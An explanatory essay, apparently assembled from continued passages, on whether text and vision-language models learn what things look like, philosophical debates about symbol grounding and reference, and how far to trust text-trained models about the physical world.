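Han and colleagues then kept the amount of text at 30 billion tokens and varied the kind. They used a language model to pick out passages of reasoning (code, mathematics and science) and passages describing the visual world (objects, their appearance and their positions). Scores rose until reasoning made up about 75 per cent of the text. A small amount of visual description helped, but adding more made little difference.

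They also tried 30 mixtures of the two. The table shows the average scores for some of them, in per cent.

| Share of reasoning | 5% visual description | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.7 | 31.3 | 31.8 |
| 60% | 31.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 |
| 70% | 31.9 | 32.3 | 32.6 |
| 80% | 31.5 | 32.4 | 32.2 |

All 30 scores lie between 30.7 and 32.7. Han and colleagues used a single random seed, so they can't say how much retraining on the same mixture would change the score, and the difference between 32.7 and 32.6 means little. The overall pattern is more convincing. At all eight levels of reasoning they tried, increasing visual description from 5 to 15 per cent raised the score by 0.5 to 1.3 points. At the two levels where they also tried 30 per cent, the score then fell by 1.1 points.

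A larger test compared two models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. Han and colleagues had chosen one model's text mixture for language tasks, and the other model's mixture had more reasoning text. The model with more reasoning text scored 38.6 per cent on image tasks, against 37.3 for the other. But it also did better on the language tasks, so its advantage may not be specific to vision.

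Some of these scores don't depend on vision, because vision-language models sometimes answer without using the image. When Han and colleagues added a round of training on the image questions with the images removed, both large models' scores rose by about 0.9 points, compared with 1.3 points from the better mixture of text. Some of the gain from reasoning text may therefore come from more informed guessing.

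Han and colleagues distinguish reasoning about images from perceiving what is in them. They repeated the experiment with three encoders, and more reasoning text helped with the reasoning questions each time. Perception showed no trend common to all three. Broad web text seemed to help perception most, especially with small and medium-sized objects, but no specific kind of text stood out.

They also removed some of the visual training examples. Removing those about perception lowered scores most for reading text and charts and for general questions about images, while removing those about reasoning had less effect. They conclude that perception depends more on the encoder and the visual training, and that reasoning comes mostly from text. But their source collection had 1.8 million perception examples and only 0.6 million reasoning examples, so the two removals were not an equal test. The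 results from different encoders support the conclusion better, as does GPT-J's failure to name animals when it had to rely on BEIT.

The models remained poor at explaining their answers even when trained on more reasoning text. As the proportion of code in the training text rose from zero to 100 per cent, the share of explanations that another model judged logically sound rose from 4.5 to 9.5 per cent, and the average explanation became more than six times as long.

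### Drawing with code

Code may help partly because some of it describes pictures. A program that draws a bicycle specifies the position and size of the wheels and the colour of the frame. It is still text, but it contains exact positions that prose usually leaves out.

In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested what language models know about appearance before they are given images. They asked GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4 without image input to write programs that draw shapes, objects and scenes. The models could draw a chef beside a counter with jars and a birthday boy with a car-shaped cake. They drew shapes best and scenes worst. They had trouble with textures, precise shapes and the places where objects touch, and, surprisingly, with digits.

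Asking a model to improve its own program often produced a better drawing. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5 drew nearly as well as GPT-4. Nobody had told it what was wrong, so it must already have had information that it hadn't used in its first attempt.

The models were much worse at recognising drawings. Sharma and colleagues had people draw objects and scenes, converted the drawings into code, and asked the models to choose the right description from five, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. GPT-4 scored 23 per cent for objects and 21 per cent for scenes. GPT-3.5 scored 23 per cent for objects and 38 per cent for scenes. Being able to draw a typical bicycle is evidently not enough for a model to recognise someone else's drawing of one from a list of lines and coordinates.

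Sharma and colleagues also trained an image network on the models' drawings instead of photographs, then used labelled photographs to fit a simple classifier to its output. The classifier identified 36.2 per cent of new photographs correctly, compared with 55.6 per cent when the network was trained on real photographs and 4.4 per cent when it was untrained. Training the network on patterns from programs written by people gave 44.8 per cent, so much of the benefit can come from varied shapes and textures. The result therefore doesn't show that the drawings taught the network what particular objects look like.

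### Do images improve answers given in words?

If training on images fills gaps left by text, a vision-language model should know more about the physical world than a text-only model, even without being shown a picture. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* examines this with two text-only tests. The first uses 349 sets of three words to check whether a model represents a word such as "small" as closer to "little" than to "big". The second has 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, such as which fruit has the roughest skin. The table compares text-only models with vision-language models built from them.

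| Text-only model → vision-language model | Word test (%) | Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT → VisualBERT | 72.2 → 64.2 | – |
| Vicuna 7B → LLaVA 1.6 | 57.6 → 58.5 | 38.3 → 41.6 |
| Mistral 7B → LLaVA 1.6 | 67.1 → 66.8 | 43.0 → 45.6 |
| Qwen2 7B → Qwen2-VL | 63.3 → 63.0 | 49.4 → 51.0 |
| Qwen2 72B → Qwen2-VL | – | 62.3 → 63.9 |

BERT, a small model from 2018, had the best score on the word test, just ahead of CLIP's 71.1 per cent. On the questions, training with images raised scores in all four comparisons, but by only 2.3 points on average. People scored 86 per cent.

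The word test poorly measures what a model has learned about the senses, because it relies on a single similarity score and opposites occur in similar sentences. Many models placed "black" closer to "white" than to the rare word "sable", and "unwrinkled" closer to "wrinkled" than to "smooth". The test also uses only the last layer, which matched colour space less well than the best layers did in the study by Loyola and colleagues. BERT's high score doesn't mean it has learned more about size. When completing a sentence that called hummingbirds the "…" birds in the world, it gave "largest" a probability of 0.47 and "smallest" only 0.13.

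The questions are a better test, and the models did worst on those about space, such as which way the opening of a 7 faces after a 45-degree anticlockwise rotation. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* attributes the small gains to training on still images with captions, which capture only surface features. Training GPT-4o-mini on 1,120 of the questions raised its score on the rest from 58 to 79 per cent. Some of that gain probably came from learning what the question writers counted as correct, because the trained model scored 100 per cent on questions about properties of colours, where people scored only 66. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current models do.

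More recent evidence also points to the training. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) gave models programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums, with the lines in random order, and asked them to count each shape. The vision-language models did well when given the finished picture. When given only the program, they did about as badly as the text-only models they were built from, and probes found no more visual structure in their activations than in those of the text-only models.

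Singh and colleagues then trained a copy of one vision-language model to bring its activations closer to the original's when the original received the picture and the copy received only the program. The copy became substantially better at counting shapes from programs, even though this training included no questions or answers about counting. So images can help with problems stated in words, at least in this artificial task, if the training links the words to the pictures closely enough. Ordinary training on questions about images doesn't require a model to work out what a description would look like.

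Ordinary visual training sometimes helps with text. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared seven vision-language models with their text-only counterparts on questions about written descriptions of scenes. For example, a model might be given a description of a dog on a surfboard and asked whether the scene contains any mammals. In six of the seven pairs, the vision-language model did better. But when Qin and colleagues asked directly whether one kind of thing belongs to another, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. Visual training apparently improved how the models used their knowledge of categories, without adding much to that knowledge.

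Visual training may improve a text-trained model for reasons other than the images. It usually includes many questions about scenes, and this practice alone could make the model better at answering questions about written scenes. Qin and colleagues found that the strongest vision-language model did better on categories whose members look alike. This relationship was weaker and statistically unreliable in its text-only counterpart. These results suggest that images played some part, but they do not establish that images caused the improvement. Training another copy of the text-trained model on the same questions, with written descriptions instead of pictures, would help separate the effect of the images from the effect of the practice.

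## Can words learned only from words refer to things?

A language model trained only on text can write many true sentences about lemons, but philosophers disagree about whether its word "lemon" refers to lemons. This question is easy to confuse with whether the model understands the word and whether it knows what the yellow of a lemon looks like, but the three questions can have different answers. Someone who copies out a Finnish sentence without knowing Finnish has written words that refer to things, but does not understand them. A scientist born without colour vision may understand the word "yellow" better than most people do and still not know what yellow looks like.

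### A dictionary with no way out

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its modern name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so each unknown word leads only to more unknown words. Harnad thought this would be difficult but possible for a person who already speaks another language, since codebreakers do something similar by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible for a learner with no first language, even with everything ever written in Chinese to read.

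Harnad starts from the premise that a symbol's shape does not determine what it stands for. A purely symbolic program works only with the shapes of symbols, and definitions connect symbols only to other symbols. He concludes that nothing in the program ties any symbol to a thing, so whatever meaning its output has comes from the people who read it.

His proposed solution is to connect some basic words to the senses. A system that can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes", and then recognise the first zebra it sees. This resembles Locke's account of how definitions build complex ideas.

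Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that adding senses doesn't solve the problem. Linking the word "horse" to an inner image of a horse connects one internal state to another, and something still has to make the image about horses. Harnad agrees that an image in a camera doesn't mean the thing in front of the camera. He answers that a system's symbols are meaningful if it can tell horses from mules, name them and describe them, because it then has a causal connection to horses. That is plausible, but on this view symbols get their meaning from the causal connection, which might also run through other people's senses.

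### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply a similar argument to language models. They define meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Text contains the expressions but not what the speakers had in mind. A system trained only to predict text therefore has only one side of the relation, which Bender and Koller argue is not enough to learn it.

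They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", which had followed similar messages before. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no useful answer.

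This has not held up well as a prediction about what text-only systems can write. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear emergency, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Three years later, Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that language models often gave plausible replies to requests like the one about the catapult.

However, good advice would not refute the whole argument. Bender and Koller also claim that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects. The octopus has eyes and arms, so it could find one from the description "hard, round and hairy" if it knew what those words stood for, but it learned those words from the cable too.

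The most vulnerable premise is that text contains only words and nothing of what the words refer to. Bender and Koller discuss a model trained on a huge collection of programs without observing what the programs do. Critics replied that such collections include tests, in which a programmer writes, for example, that a calculation should give 4. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could get something from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, and they count that as partial grounding.

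### What could a learner get from true equations?

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this dispute into a mathematical problem. Their imaginary learner is a program that can look up whether any two expressions, such as "2+2" and "4", have the same value in a given context. The answers are always correct, and they represent what a perfect learner might extract from text whose writers mostly assert true things. The learner must label every expression, and it succeeds if a second program, which has no access to these answers, can use the labels to tell which expressions have the same value in which contexts.

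This is always possible if the language is *strongly transparent*, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in simple arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings of characters in a fixed order and labels each expression with the position of the first string that has the same value. If the first string equal to four is "4", at position 53, then "4", "2+2" and "1+3" all get the label 53.

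It can become impossible when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues prove this with a family of languages, each built around a hidden number M, which can be any whole number or infinity. Each program in a language contains an ordinary number n and prints whether n is less than M. Suppose the learner asks about values of n up to 1,000 and finds that all of them are less than M. M could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001. Wherever the learner stops, a finite M just above the largest n it asked about would have produced the same answers as an infinite M. The learner therefore gives the same labels in both cases, although the correct answers differ for larger values of n.

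To succeed, the learner has to be right in every context. If n could not exceed 1,000, about ten questions would be enough, because each could halve the range of possible values of M. The result also has little to do with text in particular. A person who ran the programs and watched the screen could not establish that M is infinite either, because however many times they ran them, their senses would give them only finite evidence.

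The positive result doesn't refute Bender and Koller, though. A learner could give "2+2" and "4" the same label without connecting either to four coconuts. Merrill and colleagues also say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) explains that natural language is not strongly transparent. For example, Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, but someone can believe that Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Clemens did.

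### Is reference needed for meaning?

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice", which isn't an object anyone can point to, and "aphid-sized accordion", although no such thing exists. Even a postage stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. It is a stamp roughly because someone pays for it so that a letter will be delivered. According to this *conceptual-role* theory, a word's meaning lies largely in how its concept relates to other concepts, as the concept of a stamp relates to payment, letters and delivery.

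Text can teach many of these relations because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movement. They accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, including what coconuts look like. But they think an incomplete concept can still have meaning, as people's concept of water did long before anyone knew its chemical composition.

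A thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam poses the biggest problem for this theory. On an imaginary planet called Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different substance, XYZ. Before chemistry developed, people on both planets would connect "water" with rain, thirst and rivers in the same way, yet their words would refer to different liquids. So conceptual role doesn't determine reference.

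Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they treat reference as one optional part of a word's meaning. That works well for "justice" but less well for "lemon". A sentence about how much lemons weigh is true or false because of actual lemons, so a theory that omits the connection to them leaves out what matters most. Lake and Murphy, in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, also object on psychological grounds that language models are fairly good at judging how similar words are but fall short of human word meaning in many other respects. Piantadosi and Hill agree that much is missing and expect better models to fill in more of it.

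### Can structure pick out the things?

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five positions. His own view goes further than Piantadosi and Hill's. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, he argues that a learner can probably recover reference itself from raw text, because higher-order patterns among words are stable across languages and kinds of data. If colour words relate to each other much as colours do, a learner might match the two sets of relations and work out which word names which colour. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* uses the measured similarity between text and image models to make a related case against the octopus argument.

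In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for appeals to structure, in response to Bertrand Russell's theory that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. He pointed out that any collection of things can be given any structure, as long as there are enough of them. Putnam later made a similar argument about language. Suppose the world contains only a lemon, a lime and a brick, and someone changes what the names refer to, so that "lemon" refers to the lime, "lime" to the brick and "brick" to the lemon.

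| Word | Usually applies to | Now applies to |
|---|---|---|
| "the lemon" | the lemon | the lime |
| "the lime" | the lime | the brick |
| "the brick" | the brick | the lemon |
| "yellow" | the lemon | the lime |
| "sour" | the lemon and the lime | the lime and the brick |

"The lemon is yellow" is still true, because "the lemon" now refers to the lime and "yellow" now applies to limes. "The brick is sour" is still false. In general, let π(a) be the thing that takes the place of a, and reinterpret each descriptive word F as F′, so that:

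F′(π(a)) is true exactly when F(a) is true

The same rule applies to relations such as "heavier than". Every sentence keeps its truth value, so more text can't rule out the new interpretation.

The obvious reply is that the new meanings are absurd. The philosopher David Lewis argued that words refer, as far as possible, to natural groups, and things that stand in for yellow things don't form one. Isaac calls the worry that a match in structure preserves only the number of items "famous, yet misguided", because it applies a narrow idea from set theory to richer cases. This helps Søgaard's argument, since the similarity between red and orange is a real relation, not one invented to make the structures match, and most rearrangements fail if only real relations count.

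But something has to restrict the interpretation to real relations, and a written instruction can't do it, because its words can be reinterpreted too. Putnam raised the same objection to the theory that "lemon" refers to whatever causes people to use the word. Adding this theory to the text only adds another sentence to reinterpret. Defenders of the theory reply that causation fixes the reference whether or not anyone describes it. This reply is convincing, but it relies on causation, not structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise conclude that a match in structure can help establish reference only in combination with causes and history.

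### Turning the compass

Some rearrangements give words only ordinary meanings. Suppose a learner knows "north", "east", "south" and "west" only through their relations to one another, and someone turns the map clockwise by 90 degrees, moving each point from (x, y) to (y, −x). A village 3 km north of the church, at (0, 3), moves to (3, 0), which is 3 km east. If "north" now means east, "east" means south and so on, every statement about the map still holds. Distances are the same, "north" is still opposite "south", and someone facing "north" who makes a quarter turn clockwise still faces "east".

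The next table gives the number of ways the four words could match the four directions, before and after someone shows the learner which way is north.

| What the learner knows | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No relations between the words | 24 | 6 |
| Which directions are opposite | 8 | 2 |
| Also which direction comes next clockwise | 4 | 1 |

With enough structure, one fixed point determines all the rest. But the last row assumes that the learner already knows which way is clockwise. If it learned "clockwise" from text as well, someone could flip the map and swap the words "clockwise" and "anticlockwise" without making any sentence false. The learner would then need a second fixed point, such as east. South would not help, because it has to be opposite north.

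Real text is less symmetrical than this map. For example, people write that the sun rises in the east, so a reader who knows what "sun" and "rises" refer to could rule out the turned map without a compass. A learner who doesn't know what any of the words refer to can't do this, because "sun" and "rises" could refer to something else too.

In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested how much language models can do with a few examples that link words to positions. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the experiment, the researchers drew small grid worlds out of text characters, in which the position of a special character illustrated a term such as "left" or "north". They gave models labelled examples, then tested them on new grids and on related terms missing from the examples. Someone who had seen examples of "left" should be able to work out "right".

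Smaller models failed to generalise in this way, but GPT-3, the largest, succeeded, and its mistakes were understandable. It generalised even when the researchers rotated the worlds. This matters because GPT-3 had presumably read many descriptions of maps with north at the top, and relying on them in a rotated world gives the wrong answer. To answer correctly, the model has to take the orientation from the examples and combine it with the relations between the directions.

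Patel and Pavlick also asked models to turn colour words into the codes that screens use, after giving them examples. GPT-3 did well at this too, but it may have memorised some of the codes from web pages. In principle, four examples could be enough. A linear map with a shift from one three-dimensional colour space to another has 12 unknown numbers, and each matched colour gives three equations, so four colours determine the map if they don't all lie in one plane. This works only if such a map fits every colour exactly. Text-only models match human colour space only roughly, so they would need more examples and would still be unreliable about shades.

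The experiment shows that text can provide most of the structure, leaving little for examples to settle. The examples still matter, since the researchers had to supply them. The grids were also text, so GPT-3 connected "left" with the position of a character in a string, but not yet with anything to a person's left in physical space.

### Names with a history

The people who wrote the text may have already connected its words to things. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two cases. In one, ants happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. In the other, a logic student, Luke, sends the same words in a text message. Luke has heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from a single sentence making this claim, which is false because Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke has still said something false about Peano, while the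 ants haven't said anything.

Luke can refer to Peano even though his only substantial belief about Peano is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this with the *externalist* theories of Saul Kripke and Putnam, in which reference depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind. In Kripke's version, as *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes it, someone first gives a thing its name, in what Kripke called a baptism, and other people then pass the name on in a chain of communication. Putnam added that speakers can rely on experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm", because other people can tell the difference.

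If a language model learns "Peano" from the sentence that Luke read, its word has the same history as his. A word's history also answers the permutation argument. "Lemon" refers to lemons because people have used the word for them, even if another interpretation would make the same sentences true.

A word's history may not be enough for a new speaker to refer with it, because Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use the name as others had. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" lacks that intention and starts a new chain. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that speakers may need to intend to follow their community's use, but only in the minimal way that a small child does without being able to explain what reference is. They leave open whether language models have this intention. Baggio and Murphy reject the externalist argument because they are internalists, who hold that meaning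 depends on what is in the speaker's mind.

Mandelkern and Linzen support their case with the example of Izzy, who has been isolated since birth except for a screen that displays text and sends his replies. If he learned to communicate competently through it, most people would probably agree that he could refer to Peano. But Izzy is an unusually favourable example. He has a human mind and wants to get out, so readers readily assume he has the intentions that a language model may lack.

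In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald make a case that doesn't require such intentions. They consider a program that chooses each word according to which words followed the previous 1,000 or so in its source text. Such a program mostly copies, and a copied "Shakespeare" still refers to Shakespeare, as it would in a photocopy. They think that, with the right causal connection, individual words can also refer when a program picks each one without regard to the words before it, although the output as a whole is nearly always gibberish.

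This makes it likely that a language model's words refer, at least in the way that words in a book do. But if photocopies pass the test, passing it shows very little about the model. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether the words refer from whether the model refers to anything by using them.

### What the training rewards

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's internal states can be about things in the world, apart from how people interpret its words. In their view, an internal state represents something only if it is causally connected to that thing and has a function that it can fail to perform. Smoke carries information about fire but can't be wrong about it. Nerve cells that detect edges in a scene evolved to do so, and one that responds when there is no edge has failed at its function.

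Language models can get information about the world through the people who wrote the text. Most people know about enriched uranium in the same way, because they have only heard about it from others. But predicting the next word sets the wrong standard of success, because a model that correctly predicts the end of a false sentence has made no mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training on human ratings changes this. When raters reward truthful answers, the model's success depends partly on what the world is like. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't directly rule this out, because they limited it to systems trained only to predict text.

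Raters reward answers that seem true to them. If they share a false belief, training rewards the model for repeating it, so the model's function may be only to satisfy raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a representation doesn't have to be accurate often. A prey animal's alarm is about predators even if there is usually no predator there. This reply works if the facts influenced enough of the ratings to shape the model. It is weaker for subjects that raters couldn't check.

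Their account surprisingly implies that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine a network trained to predict complete recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, felt and done. It would have far more information about the world than a text-only model, but it too would have only recordings. They also argue that CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, is a worse candidate for reference than a text-only chatbot trained on ratings, because nothing in CLIP's training rewarded truth. That seems too strict, since matching a picture of a dog with "cat" looks like an error about the world, or at least about the picture.

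### From reference to understanding

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's internal states may represent things without understanding them, just as a nerve cell can represent an edge without understanding edges. They don't claim that language models understand anything. The best-known argument against understanding comes from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters. He could answer perfectly without understanding a word. Critics reply that he is only one part of the system, which might understand Chinese as a whole even if he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and still understand nothing, but his critics doubt that introspection could settle whether following such a vast set of rules would amount to understanding.

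Pavlick thinks it is too early to settle the question. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), she argues that researchers should study whether a model's representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide, instead of relying on thought experiments alone. One objection is that looking inside a model can't reveal what its words refer to if reference depends on the words' history. Someone on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have identical brains and still refer to different liquids when they say "water".

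Her proposal is more promising for understanding. Researchers can test whether a model uses the same information about sharpness when it describes a knife and when it suggests something else to cut with, and whether changing that information changes both answers. The results would show whether the model's knowledge is connected in the way understanding seems to require, though they would not settle what understanding is. About half of the researchers polled in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

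### What red is like

Frank Jackson used Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, to argue that physical facts are not the only facts. He later abandoned the conclusion, and many philosophers reject it. Lewis argued that Mary gains no new fact, only new abilities, such as recognising and imagining red. Others think she learns an old fact in a new way. But on both views, seeing red gives her something that reading had not.

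Daniel Dennett denied even that. He argued that people underestimate what knowing everything would involve, and that Mary could recognise red at once by working out in advance how she would react to it. Perhaps she could, but she would still need to have the reaction, and a text-only learner has no colour vision to react with. In a real case somewhat like Mary's, Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist born without colour vision, wrote that his thorough knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour did not help him grasp what colours are really like.

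Locke's inverted spectrum, in which violets give one person the sensation that marigolds give another, resembles the turned compass. One objection is that colours are not that symmetrical. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so a person with the two swapped would give odd answers about which is lighter. This rules out many simple swaps, but it doesn't show that a complete description of how colours are related would tell anyone what red looks like. Even if only one assignment of sensations fitted the description, a learner would need to have had some sensations to use it.

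Public language may not depend on these experiences matching. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined that everyone has a box that only they can look into, and calls whatever is inside it a "beetle". Xie and Alanwar explain that the word would work in conversation even if the boxes contained different things. Similarly, two people with different experiences of red can both refer to red tomatoes and understand each other. People born blind can understand a good deal about how colours resemble one another and why things have them.

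David Chalmers has argued that thinking doesn't require senses. He suggests that there could in principle be a "pure thinker" that had never sensed anything but could still reason, for instance about mathematics. One objection is that every known thinker has had senses, so nobody knows whether a mind could develop without them. Chalmers can reply that how minds have developed so far doesn't make a pure thinker impossible. His argument shows that lacking senses doesn't prove a language model can't think, but it doesn't show that any language model does. A pure thinker also wouldn't know what red is like just because it could think.

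## When should a text-trained model be believed about the physical world?

A text-trained model most deserves belief when many people have observed something and written about it, and least when the answer depends on something nobody wrote down. Its statements about the physical world are second-hand reports. For example, someone weighed a lemon, someone wrote about it, and the model learned from the writing. People rely on such reports constantly, since hardly anyone has measured the distance to the moon, so a statement shouldn't be rejected just because it is second-hand. But it is still worth asking where the statement came from and how anyone could check it.

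### Witnesses and copies

Locke argued in *Of the Degrees of Assent* that a report deserves most trust when everyone who mentions the matter agrees and the listener's own experience fits what they say. His example is a report that it froze in England last winter. A text-only learner can find that reports agree, but it has no experience of its own to compare them with. The person asking the question can often supply that experience.

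Locke also cited the English legal rule that a court would accept a certified copy of a record but not a copy of a copy. A credible person's first-hand account is good evidence, but it gets weaker each time another person passes it on. He complained that people often treat a doubtful claim as certain instead, because many others have repeated it.

A small calculation shows the difference between repetition and independent observation. Suppose everyone in a chain gets a yes-or-no matter right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise reverses it. The probability that the report is still right after n people is

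½ × (1 + 0.8ⁿ)

This gives 0.90 for the witness, 0.82 for someone who heard it from the witness and 0.76 for the next person. Suppose instead that three people each look for themselves and agree. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the probability that they are right is 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) = 0.999. If two of them had copied the third, the probability would still be 0.90.

Web pages may agree because their writers each checked a fact or because they copied one another, and a model trained on those pages can't always tell which. Many pages have repeated the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the moon, and each copy makes a model slightly more likely to repeat it. Other pages correct the claim, so a large model may well learn that it is a myth, but few people bother to correct obscure mistakes. Asking a second model adds less than it seems to, because two models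 trained on many of the same pages can learn the same mistakes.

A listener can also ask a human witness how she knows. Training on text changes a model's internal numbers without recording which page contributed which fact, so a model answering from memory may be unable to give the real source. If a system searches for a page and shows it to the user, the user can trace the claim back as far as that page.

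### Who vouches for the answer?

Philosophers disagree about whether a model's answers count as testimony. Part of the disagreement is about whether testimony can create knowledge or only pass it on, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes as an open question. The accompanying *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describe a strict view, on which a chain of speakers gives a listener knowledge only if the first speaker knew it by some means other than testimony.

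On the strict view, a model's lack of senses need not matter if the chain of reports starts with someone who observed the fact. The view is harder to apply when a model combines reports into something new. For example, a model might work out that a golf club would chisel ice off a windscreen better than a ham sandwich would. Perhaps nobody knew that before, although people knew the facts behind it.

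According to Faria (2024), in *Can Conversational AIs Testify?*, the orthodox view is that chatbots are at most instruments, like thermometers. But unlike a thermometer, which is in contact with the air it measures, a text-only model has no contact with the things it describes. It is more like an almanac, which gives the usual temperature for July but not the temperature in this room. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) objects that people treat AI systems as informants rather than instruments, taking up and responding to their statements as they would a speaker's. This may accurately describe how people behave, but it doesn't show that they should treat AI systems this way.

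In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that nobody can hold a machine responsible, so its outputs justify belief only where some person accepts responsibility for them. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take on a duty to defend it. In one of his examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but can't really mean it, because the child doesn't grasp that this is a reason to leave. *AI assertion* also requires that other agents be able to sanction the speaker, and adds that the outputs must have the function of describing something. It argues that a model with only its initial training on text fails this second requirement. A forum post, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, expresses a related wish that people who assert something in public stake some reputation on it.

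Responsibility matters because a pharmacist who could lose her licence has a reason to check the dose before speaking. But a track record is also a ground for belief. If a system has given the right boiling point for 990 out of 1,000 substances, that is a good reason to believe its next answer about a similar substance, whoever is to blame if it is wrong. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that someone has to vouch for the test, and that seems right. Users therefore need to know who tested the system on this kind of question more than they need to know whether its answer counts as an assertion.

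### Passing on knowledge and testing it

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, argue that language models should be thought of not as individual agents but as cultural technologies, like writing and libraries, that help people pass on what others have found out. An earlier version, *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), contrasts passing on knowledge with seeking the truth, in which a learner makes predictions, acts on the world and revises its ideas when the results contradict them. Faithful copying spreads mistakes as efficiently as discoveries, and a model trained only on text cannot go back and look again, as a human witness can.

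They looked for this difference in two kinds of test. In one, 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults chose a substitute for a missing tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. Gjerde and colleagues give the published scores as 95.7 per cent for adults, 85.2 for children, 75.9 for GPT-4 and 58.9 for GPT-3.5. When asked which object goes best with the usual tool, GPT-4 scored 83.3 per cent and people 84.9.

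The other test used a virtual machine that lights up when certain blocks, called "blickets", are placed on it. Sometimes one block is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. The machine and the word are invented, so participants can't rely on what they already know. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several language models, which struggled to work out which blocks were blickets. But some of the models cited the team's earlier papers on blickets as the source of their answers, so the task was not entirely new to them.

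Gjerde and colleagues dispute the conclusion that learning from text may not be enough to invent new uses for tools. They point out that the gap between adults and children (10.5 points) was larger than the gap between children and GPT-4 (9.3 points), yet nobody concluded that children can't innovate. GPT-4o later matched people on a harder version of the test that Gjerde and colleagues created. They also describe a study in which GPT-4 correctly answered 82 per cent of questions about the effects of interventions, which suggests that a learner can acquire some causal reasoning without acting on anything.

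These replies weaken the claim about what models can work out, and the models in the original tests date from 2023 or earlier. But whether a model can test a claim or only repeat it still affects how far we should believe it. If every writer believed that heavy balls fall much faster than light ones, a model could not correct the error by reading more of their work, but a child could by dropping two balls from a staircase. A model that can read a thermometer or run an experiment has better grounds for its answers, because they can rest on observations as well as on what people wrote.

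### Matching trust to the claim

Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* asks readers to imagine a doctor who has never encountered a body. Such a doctor might know normal body temperature but be unable to feel whether a patient's abdomen is tense. A text-only model should likewise be trusted more on facts that can be learned from text than on judgments that require physical contact.

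| Kind of claim | Example | Reason for more or less trust | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much-described fact | Ripe bananas are usually yellow | More, because many people have seen it and written about it | Use a reference work or look at a few |
| Relation or ordering | A bear is larger than a sheep | More when the gap is wide, less when it is narrow | Look up both sizes |
| Unremarked property | How rough the back of a wardrobe is | Less, because writers mention such things rarely and selectively | Examine several ordinary examples |
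| Exact quantity | The melting point of lead | More if someone has published a measurement, less if the model must estimate | Find the measurement, with its units and conditions |
| Present state of a particular object | Whether this banana is ripe | None without a new observation | Look, touch or use a sensor |
| How an action feels | An eggshell giving way under the thumbs | Text passes on descriptions but not the sensation | Ask people who have done it, or try it |

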